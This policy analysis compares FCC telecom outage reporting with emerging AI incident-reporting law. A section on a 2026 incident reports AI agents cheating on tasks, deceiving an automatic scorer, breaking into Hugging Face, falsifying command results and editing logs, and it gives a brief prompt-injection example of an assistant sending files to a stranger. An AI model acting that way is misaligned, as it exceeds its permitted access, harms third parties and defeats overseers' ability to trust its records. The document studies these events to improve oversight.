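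The February proposal asked whether the FCC should now restrict access. Six months later it closed the reports to the public, and called this the most significant change to its original plan. It gave three reasons:

- **Attackers.** The Department of Homeland Security warned that details useful for repairing weak points could also help someone exploit them.
- **Competitors.** BellSouth and SBC, two large local telephone companies, complained that rivals had already used their outage reports in marketing campaigns. Makers of telephone switches could do the same with reports of a competitor's faulty equipment.
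- **Candour.** Companies might be "less forthright" if they knew the public would read what they wrote.

The first reason mattered most after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FCC cited no attack in which anyone had used an outage report, but a regulator could reasonably decide not to wait for one. The argument about candour is the weakest. After 12 years of public reports, the FCC offered no example of a company that had withheld facts for fear of publicity. Most reports from the voluntary trials lacked critical information even though the trials had promised confidentiality, but the comparison is imperfect because nobody had to file those reports.

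As a compromise, Sprint proposed that the FCC remove critical network details from each report and publish the rest. USTA, the local telephone companies' association, supported the idea, and Homeland Security thought it might be possible to separate out the sensitive information. But the department also wanted to protect an outage's causes, duration, location and severity, the services and equipment affected, and the repairs. That would have left little to publish except the company's name and the date. The FCC ultimately protected the reports as a whole.

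### The trade-secret exemption

American federal agencies must release their records on request under the Freedom of Information Act unless an exemption applies. The FCC relied on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone else.

Some mobile carriers argued that the government could keep outage reports secret only if companies submitted them voluntarily to Homeland Security, which would have been a strong argument against compulsory reporting. The FCC replied that agencies could also withhold information that companies had to submit. Under the test that courts then applied, an agency could do so if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. That harm had to come from competitors using the information, so embarrassment or annoyed customers were not sufficient grounds for keeping a report secret.

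The FCC concluded that outage reports would usually meet this test. It added that a terrorist attack on a company's network would also harm its business, though no court had yet decided whether the exemption covered harm of that kind. The reports are therefore presumed exempt from disclosure, but anyone may still request a particular report, and the FCC must then consider the facts of that case.

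In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court replaced the test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner no longer has to prove substantial competitive harm. A 2016 amendment still requires the agency to foresee some harm to an interest the exemption protects, and judges have disagreed about how much this adds.

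The decision makes outage reports easier to withhold, because the FCC's own rule provides the promise of privacy. If AI developers had to report incidents to a federal agency, the decision would help them in the same way. It also discourages companies from being open, since a developer that regularly publishes a type of information will struggle to argue that it customarily keeps such information private.

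### Who can still see outage reports

Homeland Security receives every electronic report in encrypted form as soon as a company files it, and can pass information to other authorities. FCC staff analyse the reports and share their findings with industry bodies, leaving out sensitive details.

State governments had no direct access until 30 September 2022, when an order that the FCC had adopted the year before took effect. Massachusetts' telecom department had told the FCC that access would have given it timely information about a recent telephone outage, and would have spared companies repeated calls from different officials. ATIS, the industry standards body, doubted that outage reports would generally help to restore service or save lives. The FCC sided with the states but set strict conditions:

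- An agency must cite a law that makes it directly responsible for managing emergencies or supporting first responders.
- It can see only outages in its own territory, and only reports filed since the order took effect.
- It normally gets no more than five user accounts, which cannot change the data, and the users need security training every year.
- If someone requests a report under the state's public records law, the agency must let the FCC decide whether to release it.
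- It may not use the reports to protect consumers, review mergers or pursue a contract dispute.

Even these agencies cannot see some reports. The FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022) excludes from sharing the near-miss reports on high-capacity circuits that have run without a backup for more than four days. Only federal users can see reports on undersea cables.

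Local governments have no direct access to the reports, because the FCC feared that thousands of extra users would make leaks more likely. A state agency may give them information about a specific emergency that is imminent or under way, but does not have to, according to *FCC Releases Order to Allow Sharing of Communications Outage Information*, a notice from NATOA, an association of local telecom officials. Emergency managers may therefore have to rely on a state agency to learn how widely telephone service has failed in their own city.

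The FCC's *Resilient Networks; Disruptions to Communications* (2025) reported that only 22 federal, state, tribal and territorial agencies had obtained access in almost three years. Several others had declined because they found the requirements too burdensome. The FCC had estimated that applying took five hours and renewing each year took about as long, so the legal commitments may deter agencies more than the paperwork does.

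### What secrecy costs

The FCC keeps outage reports confidential, so a customer choosing between two mobile companies cannot use them to find out which one fails more often, and a researcher cannot use them to test whether one company's outages last longer in poor neighbourhoods. In 2021 the FCC refused a request to give "advocates, researchers and the public" direct access, saying this would make confidentiality meaningless.

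State agencies may publish totals, but only if they combine reports from at least four companies and hide each company's identity. If a total covered two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With four, a company can learn only the combined figure for the other three. The minimum also prevents a state from publishing a total for any county where fewer than four companies filed reports, and the counties with the fewest companies are likely to be rural.

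Secrecy also leads to duplicate reporting. A state that cannot see the federal reports has good reason to demand its own. CenturyLink, a telephone company, told the FCC that about 34 states had outage reporting rules, most of which differed from the federal ones.

Some participants in the 2021 proceeding objected that many reports contain nothing sensitive. The FCC answered that nobody had offered a practical way to tell which ones do, and that harmless reports might together reveal a dangerous pattern. But it had not asked for comments on the question, and left it open. In 2025 the FCC suggested publishing more of the daily reports that companies file during disasters. It thought researchers might then find problems specific to one company, and that greater openness would increase competition. The FCC did not adopt the idea in its May 2026 order, and those reports remain presumptively confidential.

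Other governments tell the public somewhat more. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes yearly figures on the causes and size of telecom incidents across Europe, which help researchers study what goes wrong but don't name the companies. Australia tightened its rules after a failure at the telephone company Optus cut off about 10 million customers in November 2023. Since the end of 2024, telephone companies there have had to tell customers about major outages and keep them informed until service returns, which helps people decide what to do that day. Neither the European figures nor the Australian notices give customers a full record for comparing companies.

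### Confidentiality in the AI laws

California protects AI reports more firmly than the FCC protects outage reports. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the state's public records law does not cover reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of the risks of using their models internally, or reports from whistleblowers. The exemption is unconditional, so a newspaper cannot use that law to obtain an incident report by showing that its release would do no harm.

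The state's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law provides no way to share the lessons of an incident with other developers.

From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce a yearly summary for the legislature and governor, with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult with so few frontier developers. If the summary mentions one loss of control that injured someone, readers will probably know which company was involved, but they will learn little if the Office removes enough detail to prevent this. If California applied the FCC's minimum of four companies, it could not publish anything in a year when only three developers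 had reported. The first summaries may be nearly empty anyway, since officials decided that even the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported.

Another clause could leave the state with no reports to summarise. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, and a developer can then comply by following the federal rule, even if that rule does not require any report to California. This spares developers from filing twice, but before designating such a rule, the state should insist on receiving copies of the reports.

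New York's general public records law lets an agency withhold a company's information if disclosure would substantially injure its competitive position.

The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, but it also requires them to share some information with one another. A national authority that learns of a serious incident must notify the European Commission immediately, and if the incident breached fundamental rights, it must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. California leaves comparable sharing to officials' discretion. Sharing with the industry is as weak in the EU as in California. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn from an incident with other companies.

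### Whether the FCC's three reasons apply to AI

The argument about attackers applies to some AI reports. A report might contain a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards or describe how thieves reached a developer's servers. But the danger is often temporary. A company can sometimes fix a faulty safeguard within days, whereas a telephone network with only one cable into a city may stay that way for years. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and AI regulators could do something similar. The exception is an open-weight model, because its developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

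Reports on diffuse harm would seldom help an attacker. Knowing how often a chatbot reinforces delusions, or that a hiring tool rejects too many applicants from one group, does not help anyone break into a system. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, and these contain no instructions for defeating a safeguard.

Secrecy also does more damage with AI incidents than with telecom outages. People know when their telephones stop working, even if they cannot read the company's report. Victims of diffuse harm from AI often do not know they have been harmed. If the regulator keeps the reports confidential, they may never find out, so they cannot seek help or complain.

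Competition is a better reason for withholding some parts of a report than others. An account of a failed training run could reveal methods that a developer has spent millions of dollars on, and a regulator should protect them. If a rival used a report to advertise that a developer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the developer would lose customers. That is a weaker reason for secrecy, because those customers have reason to leave if the claim is true.

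Published incident counts may mislead because developers differ in how well they detect incidents. Suppose two companies each have 100 similar incidents in a year. One searches its records carefully and finds 80, while the other finds 20. A public table would make the careful company look four times as dangerous. Telephone companies have less of this problem because large outages are hard to miss. Before publishing comparisons between AI companies, a regulator would need common definitions and some check on how thoroughly each company had searched.

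The FCC's worry about candour is more serious for AI than it was for telephones. Customers and emergency call centres can contradict a telephone company that understates an outage, but outsiders can seldom check an AI developer's account. A developer that expects its report to become public could leave out an engineer's honest guess about the cause. Private briefings can partly make up for this. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary exchanges with government as informal and shaped by agreement about what is useful to share. These exchanges may be franker than a formal report, but they also let a developer choose what officials hear.

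The best answer is to separate facts from analysis. A company can state the date of an incident, the product involved and the number of people exposed without admitting fault. Its engineers' view of what they should have done differently can stay with the regulator.

### Different reports for different readers

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, each of which can use it differently. The table shows one way to divide an incident report among them.

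| Reader | What they would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The full report, with logs and suspected causes | By the legal deadlines |
| Other developers | How the failure happened and how to look for it, without trade secrets | Within days if their models may have the same weakness |
| The public | What happened, which product was involved, who may be affected and what the company has done | At once if users can protect themselves; otherwise after a repair, or after 90 days at most |

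For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the regulator would have received the test results and the testers' doubts. Other developers would have learned that users' approval can rise while a model's advice gets worse. The public would have learned the dates of the update and that it might have encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI could also have sent this warning directly to the people who had used the faulty version, much as Australian telephone companies must contact their customers. (OpenAI published much of this information voluntarily.)

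If thieves copied a model's weights, the regulator would again receive everything, and other developers would quickly learn how the thieves got in. The public summary could wait until the company had fixed the weakness, because users could do little with the information and early publication might help other thieves.

Reports may be useless once their sensitive parts are removed. In the telecom industry's voluntary trials, organisers removed identifying details before sharing the reports, and business customers found that too little information remained to judge reliability. But the discoveries that followed the Hugging Face disclosure suggest that engineers can learn where to look from even a basic description.

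Someone must also decide what counts as sensitive. If officials judge each report separately, they will be slow, and companies will press them to remove anything awkward. The regulator could avoid most of this delay and pressure by deciding in advance which fields of the reporting form are public. SB 53 already lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in the safety documents they must publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature could extend these rules to incident summaries.

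Sharing reports with other developers is also risky, because every additional reader could leak the information. A regulator would have to decide whether a new start-up, a foreign company or a volunteer who maintains an open-weight model should receive details of an unrepaired flaw. It could give urgent details only to developers whose models probably share the flaw and send everyone else a general lesson later. This would favour established companies for a few weeks, but that seems acceptable to avoid a wave of attacks.

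The hardest choice is whether to name companies in the public summary. Naming them may punish those that look for problems and report them honestly. But people who read only that "a chatbot" gave harmful advice can't tell whether it was the one they use. A regulator could name the product whenever an incident may have harmed its users, and leave the company's name out of summaries of near misses. Companies would then have less reason to hide events that hurt nobody, though the industry is so small that some readers would still guess which company was involved.

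## What a report must explain about causes

The explanation of why the network failed is the most useful part of an outage report for anyone trying to prevent the next failure. Companies don't have to give the full explanation until the final report.

### The cause fields in NORS

According to the FCC's manual for NORS, a company must name a direct cause, which is the event that set off the outage, and a root cause, which is the underlying reason for it. A cause counts as a root cause if correcting it would stop the same or a similar problem from happening again. If a digger cuts a cable and a town loses service, the cut is the direct cause. The root cause may be that the company had only one cable into the town, since a second route would have kept the telephones working.

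The company picks both causes from a fixed list and can add up to two contributing factors. It must also explain the causes in its own words, without reusing the wording of the menus, and describe the outage in enough detail for a reader to reach the same conclusions. FCC staff can therefore check the chosen code against the story. Other fields cover:

- whether a lack of diversity, meaning missing backup routes or equipment, contributed to the outage
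- the maker, model and software version of whatever failed
- whether the company suspects malicious activity
- which of the industry's numbered best practices could have prevented the outage, which ones the company used to limit it, and whether any need changing
- what the company has done to prevent a recurrence, both at that site and elsewhere in its network

Someone with the authority to bind the company must then swear to the final report. Under the FCC's current rule, that person swears that the report is accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief, and the company swears without that qualification that the report is true, complete and accurate.

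The rule is less strict for operators of undersea cables, who give the root cause "if known" and should amend the final report if they learn it later.

### What a fixed list makes possible

The NORS list has 19 groups of causes containing more than 100 codes, and some of the distinctions are fine. A company whose buried cable has been dug up must report whether the excavator didn't give proper warning, the locating company missed the cable or marked it in the wrong place, the cable was too shallow, or the excavator simply made a digging error. These distinctions matter because each cause has a different remedy, and often a different company has to provide it.

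The list also limits when companies can blame outside events. They should use the codes for storms, floods and other such events as root causes only when they can find no cause attributable to a provider or supplier. If an earthquake destroys equipment that the company had braced badly, the root cause is hardware design.

Codes let an analyst compare companies. If 40 companies each describe a severed cable in their own words, someone has to read all 40 descriptions to learn that most of the excavators gave no warning. With codes, the analyst can count those cases in seconds and see whether the number is rising.

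The list has codes for companies that don't know what caused an outage. They can report that the cause is still under investigation, that service came back before anyone found the fault, or that nobody can determine the cause. But the list allows only one root cause per outage, and outages often have more than one.

### AT&T's outage of February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added misconfigured equipment to the company's mobile network during routine maintenance. Three minutes later the network shut down its connections as a protective measure, and every device lost voice and 5G data service. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) reports that the outage lasted at least 12 hours. The outage affected over 125 million devices in all 50 states and blocked more than 92 million calls, as well as more than 25,000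 calls to 911.

AT&T removed the faulty equipment in about two hours. Every phone then tried to re-register with the network at the same time, which overwhelmed the registration systems. Registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some 911 calls kept failing that afternoon.

| What went wrong | What difference it made |
|---|---|
| An employee misconfigured the equipment | This set off the outage |
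| No colleague reviewed the work, although AT&T's procedures required it | A review should have caught the error before installation |
| A second employee could load the change without proof of approval | The error reached the live network |
| Laboratory tests missed the error and what it could do | AT&T lost another chance to catch it in advance |
| Tests after installation were missing or inadequate | AT&T may have taken longer to find the fault |
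| Equipment further along the network had no control to contain the error | Such a control would have prevented the outage |
| Registration systems had too little capacity | Some customers stayed cut off for hours after the repair |

The direct cause is easy to name, but at least two of these failures meet the FCC's test for a root cause. Either a working review or a control in the neighbouring equipment would have prevented this outage and others like it, but neither would have helped the registration systems cope with the next mass disconnection. When several procedural causes apply, the manual tells companies to use a code for insufficient supervision or employee error. That code would put AT&T's outage in the same category as one caused by a technician pulling out the wrong plug.

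On the evening of the outage, AT&T blamed an incorrect process it had used while expanding its network. This correctly identified the trigger, but another company reading it would not have known to check its own registration capacity. The FCC's staff took five months to produce the fuller account, studying AT&T's outage reports, obtaining written answers and interviewing employees.

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) listed six industry best practices that could have prevented or limited the outage, including checking complex configuration changes before and after making them. All six had existed for almost a decade or longer. This is a good argument for the best-practice fields in NORS, because a company that ignored known advice has a different problem from one that met a new kind of failure.

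### Why the cause of an AI incident is harder to name

AT&T could identify one piece of equipment and remove it. An AI model seldom has a single broken part to remove, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. Developers can search for a training task that rewarded the behaviour, but they may find several candidates. The surest way to tell which one caused it is to retrain the model without each in turn, which is usually too expensive.

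The behaviour may also not recur, because a model can respond differently each time it attempts the same task. If it does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000 on average, a developer who repeats the task 10,000 times still has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it.

A clear record of what a model did may not show why the model did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model's aims conflict with its developer's, because the model may have had a harmless reason. Researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour, work the post calls "model forensics", have mostly found such reasons. The repair depends on the cause, since a confusing instruction needs rewriting, while a tendency to deceive may mean withdrawing the model.

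Often no single company has all the evidence. Suppose an office assistant built on a chatbot reads an email containing hidden instructions and sends confidential files to a stranger. The customer has the email on its server, the software firm that built the assistant has the record of its actions, and only the model's developer can study the model. A telephone company can also depend on a supplier's records, but NORS at least has a code for a failure in another company's network.

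### What the Hugging Face investigations could establish

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is the best test so far of whether anyone can explain an AI incident. OpenAI published a technical report in August. It also invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved.

OpenAI could reconstruct the events in detail, including the warnings it had missed:

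- **May.** Agents in training began leaving one another messages in an internal software store. Around 26 May an internal team noticed this, along with some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the store in this way. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
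- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 and 20 July.** Another alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in.

Making the connection required both companies' records. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

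OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also found evidence that its training may have contributed. The agents that started a new message board in July had been trained while the earlier one was in use. They may well have learned the habit there, though the timing alone does not prove it.

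The outside investigators focused on why the agents acted as they did. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

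Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. This explanation is more useful than "persistence" because a developer could test it by giving agents accurate information about the scorer and seeing whether the attacks stopped.

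The investigators could not run that test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible containment measure, but it also made the best evidence inaccessible. According to the investigators' report, as quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, they could not query the model, and OpenAI had told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

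Some of the remaining evidence was unreliable. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the results of their commands, although the cases the investigators saw were obviously trials of the technique. Agents also tried to edit the logs afterwards, apparently without changing the records the investigators used. To review so much material, the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6, a version of which had taken part in the attack. According to the same discussion, one of these AI analysts did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious.

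The agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessments of how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it chose the firm itself.

One reader on LessWrong argued that nobody should call the METR and Redwood inquiry independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decides whether the investigators get access next time. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement. The FCC's staff, by contrast, could decide for themselves what to ask AT&T, and they published a list of the company's failures and referred the case for possible penalties. But the criticism is too harsh on the inquiry's findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. The investigators took no payment, and they stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI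 had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### What an AI report could require

California requires only a "short and plain statement" of a critical safety incident, which a developer could write without mentioning a cause. In 2025, Dixon and Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a fuller, standard set of components for AI incident reports. These include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. An explanation of causes would belong mainly under the technical data and the circumstances, and the Hugging Face incident suggests what developers should include in it.

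| What the developer would report | Why it mattered at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and which safeguards were on | The main model was an internal prototype, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test |
| The agent's permissions, including tools, network access and credentials | Agents shared credentials for the store where they left messages |
| Which logs exist, with any gaps or signs of tampering | Agents falsified results and tried to edit logs |
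| Earlier warnings, and who decided what to do about them | Staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June |
| Monitoring that failed or was missing | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it peaked |
| Changes made, and proof that they worked | Agents found a new way round the controls after the repairs of early July |

AI has no equivalent of telecom's long-established catalogue of numbered best practices. But large frontier developers in California must publish a safety framework, so a report could at least state which of the company's commitments applied, whether staff followed them and whether they helped.

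The last row of the table would be the hardest to fill in. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems while attempting the same hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This result is useful evidence about the product, but the break-in happened in a research setting without those protections. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Proving that this monitoring works would require trials in the research setting, for example by planting known misconduct and counting how much the monitors catch.

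It takes many test runs to show that a fix for a rare behaviour has worked. To be 95 percent confident that a dangerous action now happens in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent runs in which it never occurs. A report should therefore give the number of runs as well as the result. Telecom reporting is not much stricter about testing fixes. The FCC's report cites a letter from AT&T's lawyers for the company's new review procedures and describes no test of them.

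Diffuse harm needs a different kind of explanation, because nobody can trace the cause of each harmful conversation. A developer could report whether the rate of harm rose after a particular update and fell once the company withdrew it, compared with the rate among users who never received it. If a harm has existed since launch, there may be no such comparison, and the developer could honestly report only that the cause is unknown.

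### Keeping the evidence and letting outsiders examine it

The GovAI paper that recommends reporting near misses also proposes ways to preserve data, attribute actions to particular agents and investigate incidents independently, all of which would have helped in July.

A duty to preserve data should cover the model as well as its logs. OpenAI kept the main model in restricted storage, so a regulator could in principle have required supervised tests on an isolated computer. Developers should also store logs where agents cannot alter them. Article 73 of the EU AI Act already includes part of this duty. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

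A consumer chatbot's logs contain private conversations, so keeping every log would be a mistake. A better rule would require the company to preserve the relevant records once it suspects a reportable incident, and to delete them on a fixed date after the investigation. The company would still lose some evidence from before anyone became suspicious.

Attribution means identifying which agent did something and who was running it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before the public learned whose agents were responsible. If agents' internet traffic carried an identifier, the victim could contact the right developer immediately. The developer's network would have to attach the identifier, since an agent breaking the rules might remove its own. Even then, traffic that the agent routed through someone else's computer could lose the identifier.

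Independent investigation is the most expensive of the three. METR's researchers estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, at OpenAI's expense, to study little more than a week of activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal under which companies would log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, which could take weeks or months. A final report due within 30 days would often be too early to include the results. The undersea cable rule is a better model. Under a similar rule, the developer would have to file what it knows by the deadline and amend the report when it learns more.

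The oath should also change so that a company attests to facts, such as the model version, the permissions and the dates of its alerts, and states how confident it is in its explanation of the cause. If it had to swear that it had found the true cause of a model's behaviour, its lawyers would probably advise it not to name one.

### Whether a fixed list of causes is premature

One could object that AI regulators do not know enough to write a list of cause codes like the FCC's. Telephone engineers had decades of similar failures to classify, but researchers still disagree about why models deceive their testers. A list written now might commit regulators to current theories, and companies would choose whichever code sounded least alarming. If most reports were filed under "other", the codes would add paperwork without making causes easier to count.

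This objection is right about models, but it is much weaker when applied to the companies that run them. OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. NORS already has a code for almost the same mistake, in which a power alarm works but staff do not respond properly. Excessive permissions, missing reviews, inadequate tests and unclear responsibility are also familiar causes of failure in other industries, and a regulator could list them today without settling how models think.

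Developers could describe the causes of the model's own behaviour in their own words, state what evidence supports their explanation, and choose "unknown" or "under investigation" where that is true. After a year or two, the regulator could review these descriptions and create codes for the causes that kept appearing. Companies should be able to select several causes and mark how certain they are of each, because a form with room for only one would have left out much of what went wrong at AT&T and OpenAI.

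## What regulators do with the reports, and whether it helps

A single outage report mainly helps the company that filed it. Regulators learn more by comparing many reports, and in telecom both the FCC's staff and an industry committee have done this.

### From outage reports to best practices

According to the FCC's 2004 order, its staff had used twelve years of reports to look for weaknesses and trends, and some reports led them to investigate a carrier and start corrective action. Staff also used the reports to judge whether the FCC's own policies needed changing. For example, the FCC later raised the reporting threshold for circuit failures because it was receiving too many reports about minor ones.

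The industry did much of the analysis itself. The Network Reliability Steering Committee, part of the standards body ATIS, published a quarterly review of the reports. Engineers compared the root cause of each outage with the industry's best practices, which are recommended ways of building and running networks, such as keeping duplicate power supplies and signalling links in physically separate places. If no practice dealt with the cause, experts could write one. Later reports helped them see whether it worked or needed revising.

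At one point the reports showed what the FCC called an "alarming increase" in several kinds of outage. Teams of industry experts studied the causes and wrote new practices.

| Problem found in the reports | New best practices |
|---|---|
| Cut or failed cables | 29, added to an existing 26 |
| Procedural errors | 26 |
| Timing faults, which caused a third of outages in Signaling System 7 | 3, along with other recommendations |

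Companies do not have to follow these practices, so reporting can produce the right advice without preventing the next failure, as AT&T's outage in February 2024 showed.

### The dispute over best practices

Several carriers told the FCC in 2004 that it had overstated the value of compulsory outage reports. CTIA, the wireless trade association, said that fewer than 5 percent of the industry's best practices came from those reports.

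The FCC replied that nobody had explained how they arrived at this figure. It also objected to counting all 777 best practices, because only 261 concerned network reliability, the main subject of outage reports.

The FCC could have argued more simply that the three teams together wrote 58 practices, which is 22 percent of the 261 and still 7.5 percent of the full 777. The carriers' figure therefore looks too low by their own method, unless the industry had since merged or dropped some of the 58.

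The FCC also pointed to the industry's original 175 practices, which drew on failure data that included compulsory reports. This evidence is weaker because the industry published the practices in June 1993, only 14 months after the reporting rule took effect, and probably relied heavily on other data.

Cingular, a mobile company that opposed compulsory reporting, conceded that the FCC had made "a good case" that analysing outages led to best practices. The FCC knew of no new or revised practice that had come from the voluntary trials. The industry had originally written 723 of its 729 practices for mobile networks with wireline networks in mind. Without reports on mobile outages, the FCC could not tell whether all of these practices would prevent failures on mobile networks. AI developers that borrow safety practices from other industries will have the same difficulty.

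The FCC had the better argument about where the practices came from. But both sides counted recommendations, and that count does not show whether customers lost service less often.

### Whether outages became rarer or shorter

The Department of Homeland Security told the FCC in 2004 that best practices had led to "vast improvements in system reliability". The FCC's order quotes this claim but gives no figures to support it.

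The few American numbers that can be compared do not show an improvement. GAO's survey found 282 outages in 1990 and 1991 that would have met the later threshold of 30,000 customers for 30 minutes, or 141 a year. By 2004 the FCC was receiving about 200 reports a year. The increase does not prove that networks got worse, because the later figure includes outages at airports and other special sites, and companies may have missed some outages when they answered GAO's questionnaire. The reports have been confidential since 2004, so outside researchers have not been able to use them to make a better comparison.

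A reporting rule is hard to test partly because the rule itself produces the data. Ideally, a researcher would compare wireline companies, which had to report outages from 1992, with mobile companies, which did not have to until the 2004 rules. But the FCC had no reliable record of mobile outages from those years.

The European Union publishes more, including an annual report from its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) shows that national authorities submitted 188 incidents for 2024, the most since the series began in 2012, but that users lost less than half as many hours of service as in 2023.

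| Root cause | Incidents, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | Million user-hours lost, 2023 | Million user-hours lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 96 | 113 | 3,439 | 548 |
| Human errors | 32 | 35 | 181 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 12 | 25 | 72 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 16 | 15 | 214 | 184 |
| Total, as published | 156 | 188 | 3,906 | 1,743 |

Naydenov and colleagues' own figures give only weak support for their suggestion that companies may be managing outages better and that networks may have become more resilient. The whole fall in lost user-hours came from system failures, while losses from all other causes rose from 467 million user-hours to 1,191 million. Faulty software changes and updates accounted for 2,731 million lost user-hours in 2023 and 524 million in 2024, a drop slightly larger than the fall in the total. A few very large software failures in 2023 could therefore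 explain most of the apparent improvement. The hours lost in 2024 were also about the same as ten years earlier.

The rising number of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, so companies now report outages they would once have left out. The EU also began to cover internet-based services such as WhatsApp. These services accounted for 4 percent of incidents in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022. Incidents with a "very large" impact rose from 62 in 2021 to 92 in 2024. Lower thresholds are unlikely to explain that increase, since they mainly add small incidents, but the newly covered services might, because they have so many users.

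National figures have similar problems. Romania's telecom regulator, ANCOM, counted 861 incidents in 2024. ENISA's report for the whole of Europe contains fewer than a quarter as many, because ENISA receives only the most significant ones. Romanian users lost 154 million hours of service, down from 512 million the year before, and companies made repairs faster. But incidents caused by natural phenomena also fell, from 45 to 15, so milder weather may explain some of the improvement.

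The evidence suggests that outage reports have helped engineers identify common causes of failure and write advice about them. The reports may also have made outages rarer or shorter, but nobody can separate their effect from the effects of better equipment, the weather and changed reporting thresholds.

The reports are useful for deciding what to work on, even without proof that reporting works. Cable cuts rose from 5 percent of European incidents in 2022 to 21 percent in 2024, which shows that cables need attention. A similar trend led American companies to write 29 new practices.

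### California's plans for AI reports

California's legislature intended incident reports to help the state follow the most dangerous events and respond to them in time, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports through its cybersecurity centre, which is the state's hub for information on cyber threats, according to an August statement by the Governor of California (2026). The centre's staff should therefore be well placed to understand stolen model weights or an AI agent's break-in. Their expertise in psychological harm or biased decisions is less obvious.

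The centre's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. It does not give the number of reports received or the number of staff who read them. The first official figures may appear in the yearly summary the law requires from 2027.

California also requires regular reports that do not depend on an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could show officials how each company's view of the risk is changing, but the companies design their own assessments, so the results may not be comparable.

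*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats how to handle incident reports as one of the decisions that will shape California's system for years. This includes triage, or sorting reports so that officials deal with the most urgent first. According to the report, California must also make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

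The current form makes triage difficult. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the developer to say whether the danger is over or whether other companies' models may have the same weakness. Officials need both facts to decide whom to call first, so the portal should include fields for them.

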